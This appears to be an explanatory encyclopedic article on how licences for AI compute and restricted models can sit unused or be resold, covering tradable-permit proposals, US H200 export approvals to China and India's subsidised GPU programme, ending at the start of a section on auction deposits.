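# Idle holding and resale of licences for AI compute and restricted AI models

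## What is being licensed, and what has been proposed

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is measured in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a chip carries out. The largest models need enormous amounts of compute and only a few firms make the chips, so governments that want to influence AI have often started with compute. A government that rations compute issues compute licences, which are permissions to buy, hold or use a stated amount. Developers issue model-access licences when they offer a powerful model only to selected customers.

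Idle holding means keeping a licence, or the capacity it covers, without using it, whatever the reason. Hoarding is the narrower case in which the holder could use the licence or pass it on, but keeps it idle for later gain or to deny it to rivals. Both problems are old ones in other fields, but tradable licences are unusual. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, observed that regulators seldom use trading outside environmental and natural-resource law; taxi licences and airport landing slots are among the exceptions. Most of the evidence on idle licences therefore comes from airports, radio spectrum and connections to the electricity grid, and compute resembles each of these only in part.

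### The kinds of right

Export controls license the purchase of chips. Once the government approves, a seller may ship a stated number of chips to a stated buyer, as with US approvals for sales to China. After delivery, the buyer owns hardware that lasts for years, and the government has little control over whether the buyer uses it unless it attached conditions when it granted the licence.

A licence to use compute above a cap is different because the holder may already own the chips and need only the right to run them past a certain number of operations, or a certain amount of electrical power, in a given period. This kind of licence exists mainly in proposals.

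Another category is reserved or subsidised chip-hours, which a public body sets aside for researchers or small firms at little or no charge. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource is one example. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the pilot to work with technology companies to give researchers access to private computing, models, data and software, according to the news site MeriTalk. India has put out tenders for graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips) for similar purposes. Chip-hours cannot be stored, so any hour a chip sits idle is lost.

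Access to a restricted model is less scarce than any of these. Two laboratories can use the same model at once, and one that never logs in takes nothing from the other, except perhaps a place on a short access list and some of the computing capacity that runs the model. The worry is usually about transfer, because a developer that restricts a model for fear of misuse cares a great deal about who ends up with access.

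### What a licence leaves out

Deploying licensed capacity means putting it into operation, and a licence covers only part of what that takes. The holder also needs the chips, which a licence may permit but does not supply. Other requirements are electricity, a building with cooling and network links, and people who can run the machines. In a 2025 report on what American data centres require, the AI developer Anthropic listed permits and energy alongside bottlenecks in the supply chain, finance and labour.

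Delays in other permissions can stop a company from using the chips it is licensed to have. South Korea's government drafted a decree in 2026 that would let some AI data centres skip a review of their effect on the grid. *Korea's 50 MW grid pass for AI data centres* (Sean, 2026) reports that sites outside Seoul contracting for 50 megawatts or less would be exempt, while gigawatt campuses such as SK's at Ulsan, twenty times that size, are still waiting. A company could therefore hold a licence for enough chips to fill such a campus but have no site with the power to run them.

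Some licence holders cannot deploy, for example because they are waiting for a grid connection. Others could deploy but choose not to, because they expect a better price next year or want their rivals to go without. Others use a secondary market, where holders sell or lease their licences or the capacity those licences cover. An inspector who finds idle servers cannot tell by looking whether the owner is unable to deploy or choosing not to, yet the right remedy depends on the reason. A use requirement obliges the holder to deploy by a date or to keep use above a stated level. It puts useful pressure on hoarders but may simply punish a firm that is waiting for its grid connection. Free resale helps that firm, because somebody with power to spare can take over the licence, but it also lets speculators who never meant to deploy profit. A holding charge is a recurring payment for keeping the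 licence, whether or not the holder uses it, so both the firm that cannot deploy and the speculator have to pay.

### How licences are first awarded

Primary allocation is the first award of a licence by the issuing body. In an auction, the licence goes to the highest bidder. This spares the issuing body from judging the uses itself, because a firm with a valuable use for compute can usually afford to pay more than a firm without one. However, the highest bidder may just be the most optimistic or the richest, and some winners default by failing to pay or to take up the licence. Compute is also harder to auction because half of what a bidder needs may be worth nothing to it. A combinatorial auction deals with this by letting bidders bid on whole packages and attach conditions. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute, Just Like Oil and Spectrum* (2025) explained that one bidder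 may insist on an uninterrupted stretch of machine time, while another would accept a break if someone else urgently wanted the data centre for a short time.

Under allocation by application, officials or company staff read each request and decide. They can ask who the applicant is, what it wants the compute for, how well it guards its systems, and whether it has a site and a power contract. This method suits rights that are dangerous in the wrong hands, because applicants cannot win them with money alone. However, it is slow and depends on the reviewers' judgement, and applicants have every reason to exaggerate their plans. If a licence was free to request, its holder also loses little by leaving it unused.

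The issuing body can award licences by a formula that it fixes in advance. The best-known examples come from emissions trading, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes the two common versions. Grandfathering gives each firm allowances for a fraction of its past emissions, γ × H, where H is what the firm emitted in a baseline period and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Benchmarking multiplies a firm's output by an efficiency standard, so clean producers get more than they need and dirty ones get less. Formulas are quick and predictable, but they favour existing firms. Under pure grandfathering, a new firm receives nothing because it has no past emissions.

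Export approvals and access to restricted models have so far been granted on application. It is harder to establish whether any government has ever auctioned compute rights to developers. A precedent would have helped Bornstein and Bedi, as well as Christoph in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, but neither work cites one, and both argue from carbon markets instead. The auctions that exist or are close to existing in this field are private. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* describes how the trading firm OneChronos is working on an auction for GPU time. It is meant for customers who now rent machines that turn out to lack the storage or network they need, or who lose their access to a higher bidder. The US government has encouraged such markets in its AI Action Plan, which calls for robust financial markets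 in compute, according to Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2025). But a market in machine time sells a service and does not settle who may have the compute in the first place.

### Three proposals for tradable permits

Several writers have nevertheless described how a state scheme might work. Christoph's proposal, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, applies to training, the stage at which a developer builds a model. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute use and related signs of capability, and cap the total compute available for such runs in each period. Developers would obtain permits in units of compute and could trade them. Random audits and escalating penalties would deter cheating, and revenue from permit auctions would pay for audit capacity, evaluation and safety work in countries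 that lack them.

Unusually, the number of permits a run requires depends on a risk multiplier, which is based on independent evaluators' assessment of the developer's safeguards and the scope for misuse. Christoph gives no figures, but if a run takes 100 units of compute, a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 must hold 80 permits for it, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 must hold 150. Spare permits will therefore appear even if nobody hoards them. For example, a developer that buys 100 permits and then improves its safeguards enough to earn the 0.8 multiplier has 20 left over.

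Christoph expects trading to move scarce compute to its most valuable uses, but does not say whether permits that nobody uses or sells would lapse at the end of the period, carry over, or go back to the regulator. The proposal also sets no deadline for starting a run. These gaps would matter because a developer planning one very large run may have to collect permits for months beforehand, and during that time it would look the same as a hoarder. The difficulties Christoph does list are defining a high-stakes run, stopping developers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold, and keeping the monitoring from turning into surveillance of private research. Christoph also notes that the European Union's carbon market began with too many permits and a price crash. A glut would probably leave permits idle too, since a permit that costs almost nothing is hardly worth the trouble of selling.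 Cloud providers already track use to the GPU-hour, so a regulator could at least find out which permits had gone unused.

Bornstein and Bedi, writing in January 2026, would leave training alone, since they fear that a cap on it would damage research. They want to cap inference, the running of finished models for customers, in order to save energy and give smaller firms an opening. Every company above a set number of FLOPs would receive yearly allowances. These would be free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay. The size of each company's allowance comes from a benchmarking formula:

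A = O × B × C

A is the allowance, in units of electrical power such as megawatts. O is the company's output, measured here in the FLOPs it runs. The European carbon market, cited as an example, uses a two-year rolling average of output. B is the benchmark, the power a company should need per FLOP, and it is the same for every company. Carbon schemes have set their benchmarks at, for example, 90% of average efficiency or the level of the best tenth of producers. C is an assistance factor for each company. It can be 1 for all of them, but the regulator may raise it for a company that runs on clean power and lower it for one that broke the rules the year before or acted as a monopolist.

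How much computing the allowance permits depends on the company's efficiency, E, which is its actual power per FLOP. The permitted number of FLOPs is F = A / E, or O × B / E when C is 1. In that case, a company whose output is 100 units may run 125 units if it needs a fifth less power per FLOP than the benchmark. If it needs a quarter more, it may run only 80, and has to buy allowances, cut back or become more efficient.

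The scheme therefore relies on spare allowances, which an efficient company can sell to an inefficient one or bank for a later year. Companies face harsh penalties for exceeding their allowance but none for leaving part of it unused. Bornstein and Bedi set no expiry date or use requirement, although O acts somewhat like a weak use requirement, because a company that leaves its machines idle this year reports a lower output and receives a smaller allowance later. The drawback is that a company could run pointless computations to keep its output up.

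Their mathematical model cannot help with idle allowances. In it a company picks x, the FLOPs it runs, and y, the FLOPs' worth of allowances it sells (a negative y means that it buys), so as to maximise

−x^(−k) − ax + by, subject to x + y ≤ F.

The first term is the AI system's error, which shrinks as the company computes more, and k sets how fast. The running cost per FLOP is a, and b is the market price of permission to run one FLOP. The company's best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) without the scheme and x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) with it. The second amount is smaller because every FLOP the company runs uses up permission it could have sold. If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, use falls from 10 to about 7.1, and a company with permission for 10 sells the remaining 2.9.

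No allowances are left over in the model because it covers a single year and doesn't let holders bank allowances for later years. An unsold allowance is therefore worthless, so everyone sells as long as the price is above zero. Real holders under this scheme could also wait, and the result doesn't show when they would.

The most ambitious proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, from July 2026. The group is known for its AI forecasts, but it calls this plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Countries cap their total production of compute and robots, and the cap lets compute double each year, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments sell permission to build robots or compute "to the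 highest bidder", holders can trade it freely, and the revenue goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend" (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*).

These are permits to build, and buyers pay for them before they build anything. Growiec and colleagues favour this for tax reasons, since payment is harder to evade when the state collects it before the machines exist. Paying upfront also gives buyers some reason to build or sell promptly, because money tied up in an unused permit earns nothing. A cap that doubles every year makes this year's permit a shrinking share of the total, so holding it looks like a poor investment unless demand grows even faster. The passage that Growiec and colleagues quote covers the sale and trading of permits, but not buyers who never build.

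Plan A lets companies sell their permits to anyone but restricts resale of the chips themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip buyers must register and need the government's permission to resell. A company that finds out it has no power supply can therefore sell its permit freely only if the chips have not yet arrived. After that, it needs permission to sell the chips.

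Permit holders also risk having the rules change after they have built capacity. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of *Plan A*, argues that the plan has plenty of detail on making compute visible to governments but almost none on how they would decide which uses to allow. It cites an episode from the plan's own scenario, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning while they work. American regulators become alarmed, and after heated bargaining between the two presidents, both countries ban the technique. A company that had bought permits and built capacity for that purpose would own machines it could not use as planned. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it best to let governments handle such cases as they arise.

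Members of the same group have since come closer to a use requirement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that AI companies should have to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, on serving outside customers, and perhaps 25% on safety work that they publish. If regulators calculated these as shares of only the compute in use, a company could meet both minimums with half its chips switched off. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, are worried about the work that busy chips do, and want audited disclosures of how each company divides its compute. Their sample disclosure lists 7% of compute as idle, and that figure is unchanged when they show the same company after a large shift from capabilities research to serving customers.

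### Saving a permit for later

Bornstein and Bedi borrow the idea of banking permits from carbon markets, where it makes sense. A carbon regulator wants fewer emissions, and a firm that leaves a permit unused has emitted less. Letting the firm save that permit for later gives it a reason to cut emissions early, when cutting is cheap, instead of using up its allowance before the year ends. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air so long that a tonne does about the same harm whether it is emitted in 2027 or 2029.

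When a government sets aside scarce chip-hours for universities and start-ups, the hours bring a benefit only if they are used, and banking a permit does not store any computing. If the machines can supply 10,000 chip-hours a year, the government issues permits for all of them, and holders bank 3,000, those 3,000 hours are lost unless someone else is allowed to use them. The next year, there are permits for 13,000 hours but still only 10,000 hours of machine time, on chips that are a year older.

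Letting holders save unused permits for later years may be a fault even in a scheme meant to hold AI back. Under an annual cap of 100 units, holders who save 30 in each of two years can use 160 in the third. The analogy with carbon permits fails here, because such a jump would hardly matter for emissions from thousands of chimneys but could allow a single AI model much larger than the regulator intended, trained with the benefit of two more years of algorithmic progress. Christoph's cap applies to "a given period", and would need a rule on carrying permits over before it could limit use in any particular year.

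The obvious rule is that unused permits lapse. Holders would then have a reason to use up their remaining computing allowance in the last weeks of the period, which would defeat the purpose of a scheme meant to save energy, such as Bornstein and Bedi's. An issuing body that wants its capacity used might welcome the rush, provided the work was real.

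## Where AI compute allocations have gone unused

Tradable permits for compute exist only as proposals, so there is no record of how many would go unused. But governments have rationed chips and chip-hours in other ways, and two of these programmes left much of what they allocated unused. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the sale of almost 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, but only a small fraction of them had reached mainland China by November. India signed up private firms to supply tens of thousands of GPUs at low prices, then had trouble finding enough people to rent them.

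### The terms of the American approvals

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The agreement also covered AMD's comparable MI325X chip. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest products but can still train large models.

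The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, set out the detailed terms a month later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse an application to sell such chips to China. It now decides case by case if the chip is already on sale in the United States and falls below two limits, one on processing performance and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory.

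The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for Americans. Exports of a chip to China, such as the H200, may not exceed half the number American customers have received since it went on sale. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer will guard them and screen its own customers, and list any remote users in China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from each shipment in the United States. Chips made abroad must enter the country for that test, and Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a presidential proclamation puts a 25% tariff on them when they do.

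None of these conditions deals with deployment. The exporter does not have to show that the buyer has the electricity to run the chips or that the Chinese government will let them in, and the rule sets no deadline for the buyer to switch them on.

Whether an unused approval is a failure depends on what the approvals were for. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". An approval that leads to no sale does not advance that aim. Members of Congress who opposed letting China have the chips have less reason to object when approvals go unused.

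### How many chips Washington approved

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released chip licensing records of a kind rarely made public. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China over six months, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. It cleared Tencent for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Press accounts of the records do not name the buyers approved for the remaining 607,000 or so.

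The 3.4 million chips requested are a poor guide to what Chinese companies would have bought. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reported that Alibaba sought roughly 950,000 chips and got 8% of them, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. The whole Chinese market for AI accelerators came to about 4 million chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, so half a year of requests for the H200 and its AMD equivalent nearly matched a full year of sales of all models. A buyer that expects officials to cut its request has good reason to ask for more than it needs. Applying also takes little time. The bureau estimates about half an hour of paperwork for its standard application, though the new certificates must add to that.

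### Beijing's separate permission

China can still block chips that the United States has licensed for export. Within days of Trump's announcement, Geo News' *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (2025) reported that Beijing would make each buyer apply for permission and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet its needs. Officials also called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted and what for. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* adds that officials were considering import limits tied to each company's spending on Chinese chips.

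By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had US clearance to buy the H200, but none had yet received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July Kessler told Congress that the quantity of chips sent to mainland China or Hong Kong under the licences was "trivial", as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

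The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had approved each purchase individually. Tencent's delivery was about one-fifteenth of what Washington had allowed. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. Beijing had still not agreed to large-scale imports.

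Beijing seems to have chosen the number with some care. Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of 10,000 H200s to the machines behind GPT-4-generation models, so each recipient can do serious training but has to buy Chinese chips to serve hundreds of millions of users as well. This fits a July report, cited by CNA, that officials had offered companies limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. The report put the likely total at under 200,000 chips. Even if Beijing granted all of those, more than three-quarters of the American approvals would go unused.

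In 2025 Nvidia obtained American permission to sell the H20, a weaker chip designed to satisfy the export rules, and promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of them. Beijing then told companies to stop buying them. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* describes finished pieces of silicon sitting unused at a packaging contractor after the order. The risk that Beijing would block sales the United States had approved was therefore well known before anyone applied to sell the H200.

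### The chips in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA. The public figures don't quite support reading this as a simple sequence in which companies obtain approval, buy chips, store them and then use them.

It is unclear who owns the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because Nvidia's sales appear too small to account for them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express (2026). Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly 2 million yuan ($300,000) on China's unofficial market, or about $37,500 per chip including the rest of the machine. At that price, $2.4 billion would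 pay for about 64,000 chips. Even at half that price, the quarter's sales would cover only about a fifth of the Hong Kong stock, and sales in the previous quarter were smaller still. These sales are much more consistent with the deliveries of 10,000 chips at a time than with a sale of the whole stockpile.

Most of the stored chips may still belong to Nvidia, which reportedly had 500,000 chips in inventory, according to an August article in Tom's Hardware. But the same article says that Chinese buyers must keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. This suggests that some chips there belong to customers and might be running, although Reuters' sources mentioned only storage.

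It is also unclear whether all 600,000 fall under the approvals in the committee's records. The total would fit, since it is smaller than 879,000, but the approvals cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and the committee's document does not specify which models each company applied for. The timing is also odd, because the quantity Kessler called "trivial" in July included Hong Kong. Either the stock built up in about four months or some of it arrived by a route he was not counting.

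Several companies have about 10,000 chips each inside China. There is a firm figure for approvals and a rough one for deliveries, but no published figure for how many of the chips are installed and working.

The stockpile existed despite strong demand for AI chips in China. CNA reported that by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server was being offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Chinese chips were also scarce. In a leaked transcript that Tom's Hardware describes, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators for training but was allotted 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript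 is genuine.

### Nvidia's halt, and what becomes of an unused approval

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason, but several factors may have contributed. The warehouse was full of chips that Beijing would not let in. The US administration had moved the day before to tighten its scrutiny of chip exports, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia was also setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. Nobody outside the company knows how much each factor mattered, or whether the halt is permanent.

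Until November, Nvidia was shipping what Beijing would accept, so it was Beijing's limits that left the remaining approvals idle. Since the halt, Nvidia has been leaving them idle by choice. Under its present policy, it would decline to send another 10,000 chips even if Beijing admitted them for some company. There is no evidence, however, of the motives that would make this hoarding.

Nvidia's role follows from American export law, under which the exporter normally holds the licence and the foreign buyer is only named on it. Tencent therefore has no licence that it could sell to Alibaba. The exporter can transfer a licence only once, with written approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security and to a party under US jurisdiction. Sending the chips to a buyer not named on the licence generally requires a replacement licence. In practice there is no secondary market for moving an approval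 from a company that Beijing has refused to one that it favours.

Export licences generally last four years, so an ordinary licence issued in early 2026 would run until 2030, when the H200 will be very old for an AI chip. The holder pays no recurring charge and faces no penalty for shipping nothing. The bureau can extend a licence, for instance when production delays or an emergency prevent shipment before it expires, and can revoke one at any time without notice.

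It is not known what the bureau will do with the unused approvals. It could let them expire, revoke them, or count them against the same companies in future applications. They do not seem to reduce what other companies can export, because the January rule's 50% cap counts chips exported, not chips approved. However, making the 600,000 chips now ageing in storage took up factory capacity. The rule's safeguards for American supply did not prevent this, because they concern only whether American customers have to wait.

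### How India buys computing time

The Indian government wanted the chips in its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, to be used as widely as possible. The cabinet approved the programme in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion at the exchange rate then). The mission set aside 44% of the money for compute and aimed at first for 10,000 GPUs, which start-ups, researchers and public bodies could rent cheaply. Officials thought building state data centres would take too long, according to one interviewed for the Hindustan Times article *AI mission crosses 34K GPU capacity*, so they recruited private companies to own the machines and offer them through a government portal.

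Each company bid an hourly rate for every type of GPU it was willing to supply. The lowest bid, known as L1, became the rate for that type, and the other bidders could take part only if they matched it. In the first round, the ministry announced the lowest bids on 30 January 2025 and gave bidders until 14 February to match them. Ten companies had offered 18,693 GPUs, but they accepted the lowest rates for only about 14,000, according to Hindustan Times' *India's AI mission portal's launch soon*. For example, resellers of Amazon's cloud services had bid to supply 2,400 Nvidia H100s but withdrew them when they saw the lowest rate.

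A second round in May 2025 added 15,640 GPUs from seven firms. Aryan wrote in *India likely to possess 46K graphics processing units in a fortnight* (2025) that after a third round, the ministry planned to admit any company willing to match the rates already set. The average rate was about ₹115 per GPU-hour. The government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, which would bring that rate down to as little as ₹69. By June 2026, users usually paid around ₹65.

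The winners of this auction get a place on a list of approved suppliers for three years, not a licence to use compute. The start-ups and researchers who use the compute apply for their hours. Suppliers in the early rounds were also not guaranteed customers. The government subsidised the use of GPUs and not their purchase (Indian Express, *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*), so a supplier earned nothing from a machine that nobody rented. An H100 rented all year at ₹140 an hour brings in about ₹1.2 million. A supplier could lose that much by leaving one idle, so hoarding is an unlikely explanation for what followed.

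### Onboarded, operational and in use

Indian officials usually announce how many GPUs they have "onboarded" or "empanelled". Both words mean that a company has agreed to supply the chips at the set rate, and some suppliers had not yet bought the chips when they signed up. Far fewer GPUs were available to rent, and fewer still had gone to users.

In June 2025, suppliers to the IndiaAI Mission had committed more than 34,000 GPUs, of which 14,000 were available on its portal. The government had allotted 4,423, including 4,096 to one start-up, Sarvam AI (Hindustan Times, *Access to GPUs is a national concern*, 2025). A few weeks earlier, an official had told the reporter Aryan that a government translation project had another 3,000, which the portal's total of 4,423 cannot have included. Aryan's *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges in building indigenous technology* (2025) reported that by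 September at least seven suppliers had GPUs ready that they could not rent out.

The situation had improved by December of that year. Aryan's *Govt likely to open bids to onboard nearly 12,000-15,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that over 38,000 GPUs had been onboarded by then, and officials said that nearly 25,000 were operational and in use. About a third of the total was still either not installed or not switched on for users. Commitments grew to more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), which also reports that 237 projects had used the subsidised compute by August.

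| Date | GPUs committed by suppliers | GPUs available, allotted or in use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 34,000 | 14,000 on the portal; 4,423 allotted | Hindustan Times |
| September 2025 | bids for nearly 40,000 | 8,000–9,000 occupied by four model developers | Aryan |
| December 2025 | over 38,000 | nearly 25,000 operational and in use | Aryan |
| June 2026 | over 45,000 | no figure given | Financial Express |

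The right-hand figures measure different things, so the rise from 4,423 to 25,000 probably overstates how fast use grew. None of them measures how heavily the chips were used. A chip that a start-up has reserved counts as occupied even when it is idle between experiments, and Sarvam held its GPUs for about six months.

An official told Aryan that the start was slow because India had too few large research projects. Apart from Sarvam and three other start-ups building language models, there were "no big clusters of usage". A technology executive told Singh for *India's AI compute race* that most Indian companies adapt existing models, which takes far fewer chips than training large ones from scratch.

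### Overseas sales and the five-year purchase

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* quotes a senior official who said in October 2026, about twenty months after the first bidding round, that there was still "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

The first lets suppliers sell their capacity to customers anywhere in the world. The government agreed to this at the suppliers' request, so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand picks up. Suppliers would charge foreign customers more than the L1 rate, which officials regard as a subsidised price for Indian users. This is plainly better for suppliers than leaving the capacity idle, but India may want it back. A foreign customer with a one- or two-year contract will not leave when an Indian university's application is approved, and the officials did not describe any right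 for Indian users to claim the capacity first.

The government also responded by changing the latest bidding round, for 10,000 new GPUs. It will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winners and distribute it to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply. An official said this would give suppliers a proper valuation for their machines and help them attract investors.

The commitment could be very expensive. Ten thousand GPUs running day and night for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours. The official gave two existing rates as examples, ₹57 an hour for an Intel Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for an AMD MI300X. At those rates, buying every hour would cost about ₹2,500 crore or ₹7,400 crore, whereas the mission's entire compute budget is ₹4,563 crore. The purchase may well cover only some of the hours, or the government may add money, and the rates in the new round could be lower. But the government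 will still have paid for the time before it knows who wants it. If uptake stays weak, the hours will still go unused, now at public expense, and suppliers who have already sold their time will have less reason to look for users.

### Start-ups that cannot get chips

In the same month, Indian companies were complaining that they could not find enough GPUs. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) quotes Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, who would gladly have spent more on GPUs but had been told to wait three to six months. Investors described engineering teams losing a whole quarter waiting for hardware. One investor, Rahul Agarwalla, said that start-ups could afford computing in their first year, thanks to free credits from cloud companies, but had trouble getting it.

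The two accounts can both be true. Several of the companies in that article wanted to buy the physical cards. One of them, CynLr, makes robots, and renting time on a remote server does not replace a chip inside a machine. Others might qualify for the government's portal but need something it does not have available. About 30% of the GPUs in the first round were low-end or older models. An official also told Aryan that training a language model takes a large cluster from a single supplier, so a customer that needs a thousand GPUs in one place cannot use a thousand idle ones spread across ten companies.

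The application process may keep people out as well. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research body linked to the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that a first-come-first-served system could favour institutions that are already good at writing proposals. He would give certain researchers a basic allowance with very little paperwork, and more to start-ups that show results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY instead wanted the subsidised GPUs concentrated on a few strong players. Gnani AI was one of the four start-ups first chosen to build national models, but it said in June 2025 that it still did not know how much of its computing the government would subsidise.

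Contract length is a further obstacle. Agarwalla said that customers who commit for three years find it easier to get capacity, but that a start-up can hardly forecast its needs that far ahead. The government's five-year purchase could help, because the state would make the long commitment and let start-ups use compute time in small amounts. This would benefit start-ups that struggle with contract length, but it would do little for CynLr.

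No published figures show how many of the waiting companies had applied to IndiaAI, or which chips lay idle while they waited. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much of the weak uptake is due to a lack of demand and how much to offering the wrong chips, in the wrong quantities, through a process that deters applicants.

### A missing permission and a poor match

The H200 sales stalled because the buyers needed permission from both Washington and Beijing and had only Washington's. Chinese companies wanted the chips enough to pay three times the old price for the few in circulation, and several have shown that they can deploy, or at least take delivery of, 10,000 at a time on short notice. A deadline on the American licences would have cancelled the approvals of companies that Beijing was holding back, without getting any chips into China. Beijing might have been content with that,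 because it wants those companies to buy Chinese chips.

In India, suppliers lost money on every hour their machines sat idle, and no second government prevented them from renting the machines out. But too few users came forward, and some of those who did needed something else. Putting more pressure on suppliers would have achieved little. To increase use, the government would have had to change which GPUs it accepted, how it grouped them into clusters and how people applied.

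The remedies also differ in how quickly they could work. Beijing could clear the Hong Kong stock with one decision, if whoever owns the chips still wants to send them, and the chips would be older but otherwise intact. India has to wait for research groups and start-ups to grow into the capacity it has contracted for, and it cannot recover the GPU-hours that go unused in the meantime.

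## How an auction can select a winner who cannot deploy

Neither the American chip approvals nor India's cheap chip-hours were allocated by auction. One argument for auctions is that they keep licences away from companies that will never use them, because a company with no power supply or no customers has little reason to pay much. The US Congress reasoned this way in 1993, when it allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum, to sell licences to the highest bidder. The FCC had awarded some earlier licences by lottery, and lucky applicants had made tens of millions of dollars from them. The Department of Justice's *FCC v. NextWave and Artic Slope v. NextWave*, a 2002 Supreme Court brief, explains that Congress expected auctions to stop this because bidders without an efficient and immediate plan for the spectrum generally could not afford to win.

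In 1996 the biggest winner of an early FCC auction bid $4.74 billion for its licences. It paid about a tenth of that and went bankrupt two years later, but kept the licences. Much of the spectrum went unused until 2004.

### How the wrong bidder can win

Nobody who bids for a compute licence knows exactly what it will earn. Suppose a licence will earn $60 million whoever holds it, and five developers estimate its value at $40, $50, $60, $70 and $80 million. Their estimates are right on average, but if each developer bids its own estimate, the highest bidder pays $80 million for the licence and loses $20 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) suggested demonstrating it by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

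Overpaying does not in itself leave a licence idle. A developer that has already paid 80 cannot get the money back by switching off its chips, so it still does best to use the licence and earn 60. The licence may sit idle, however, if the developer needed the extra 20 for buildings and electricity, or if it has promised the 80 but not yet paid.

Bidders also differ in how much money they can raise. A start-up that could earn 90 from a licence but can raise only 40 will lose to an established firm that would earn 60. A bank cannot easily check whether the 90 is realistic, so it charges the start-up a high rate for a loan or refuses to lend. The FCC assumed that a company able to deploy quickly and efficiently would value a licence more and so bid more. This is reasonable among bidders with similar access to money, but Congress worried from the start that auctions would favour incumbents with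 established revenue.

Limited liability can instead favour bidders with little to lose. The owners of a company can lose only what they have put into it. A company that wins a licence on credit keeps the profit if the licence proves valuable, but if it proves worth less than the bid, the company can default and leave most of the loss to the seller.

### What a deposit changes

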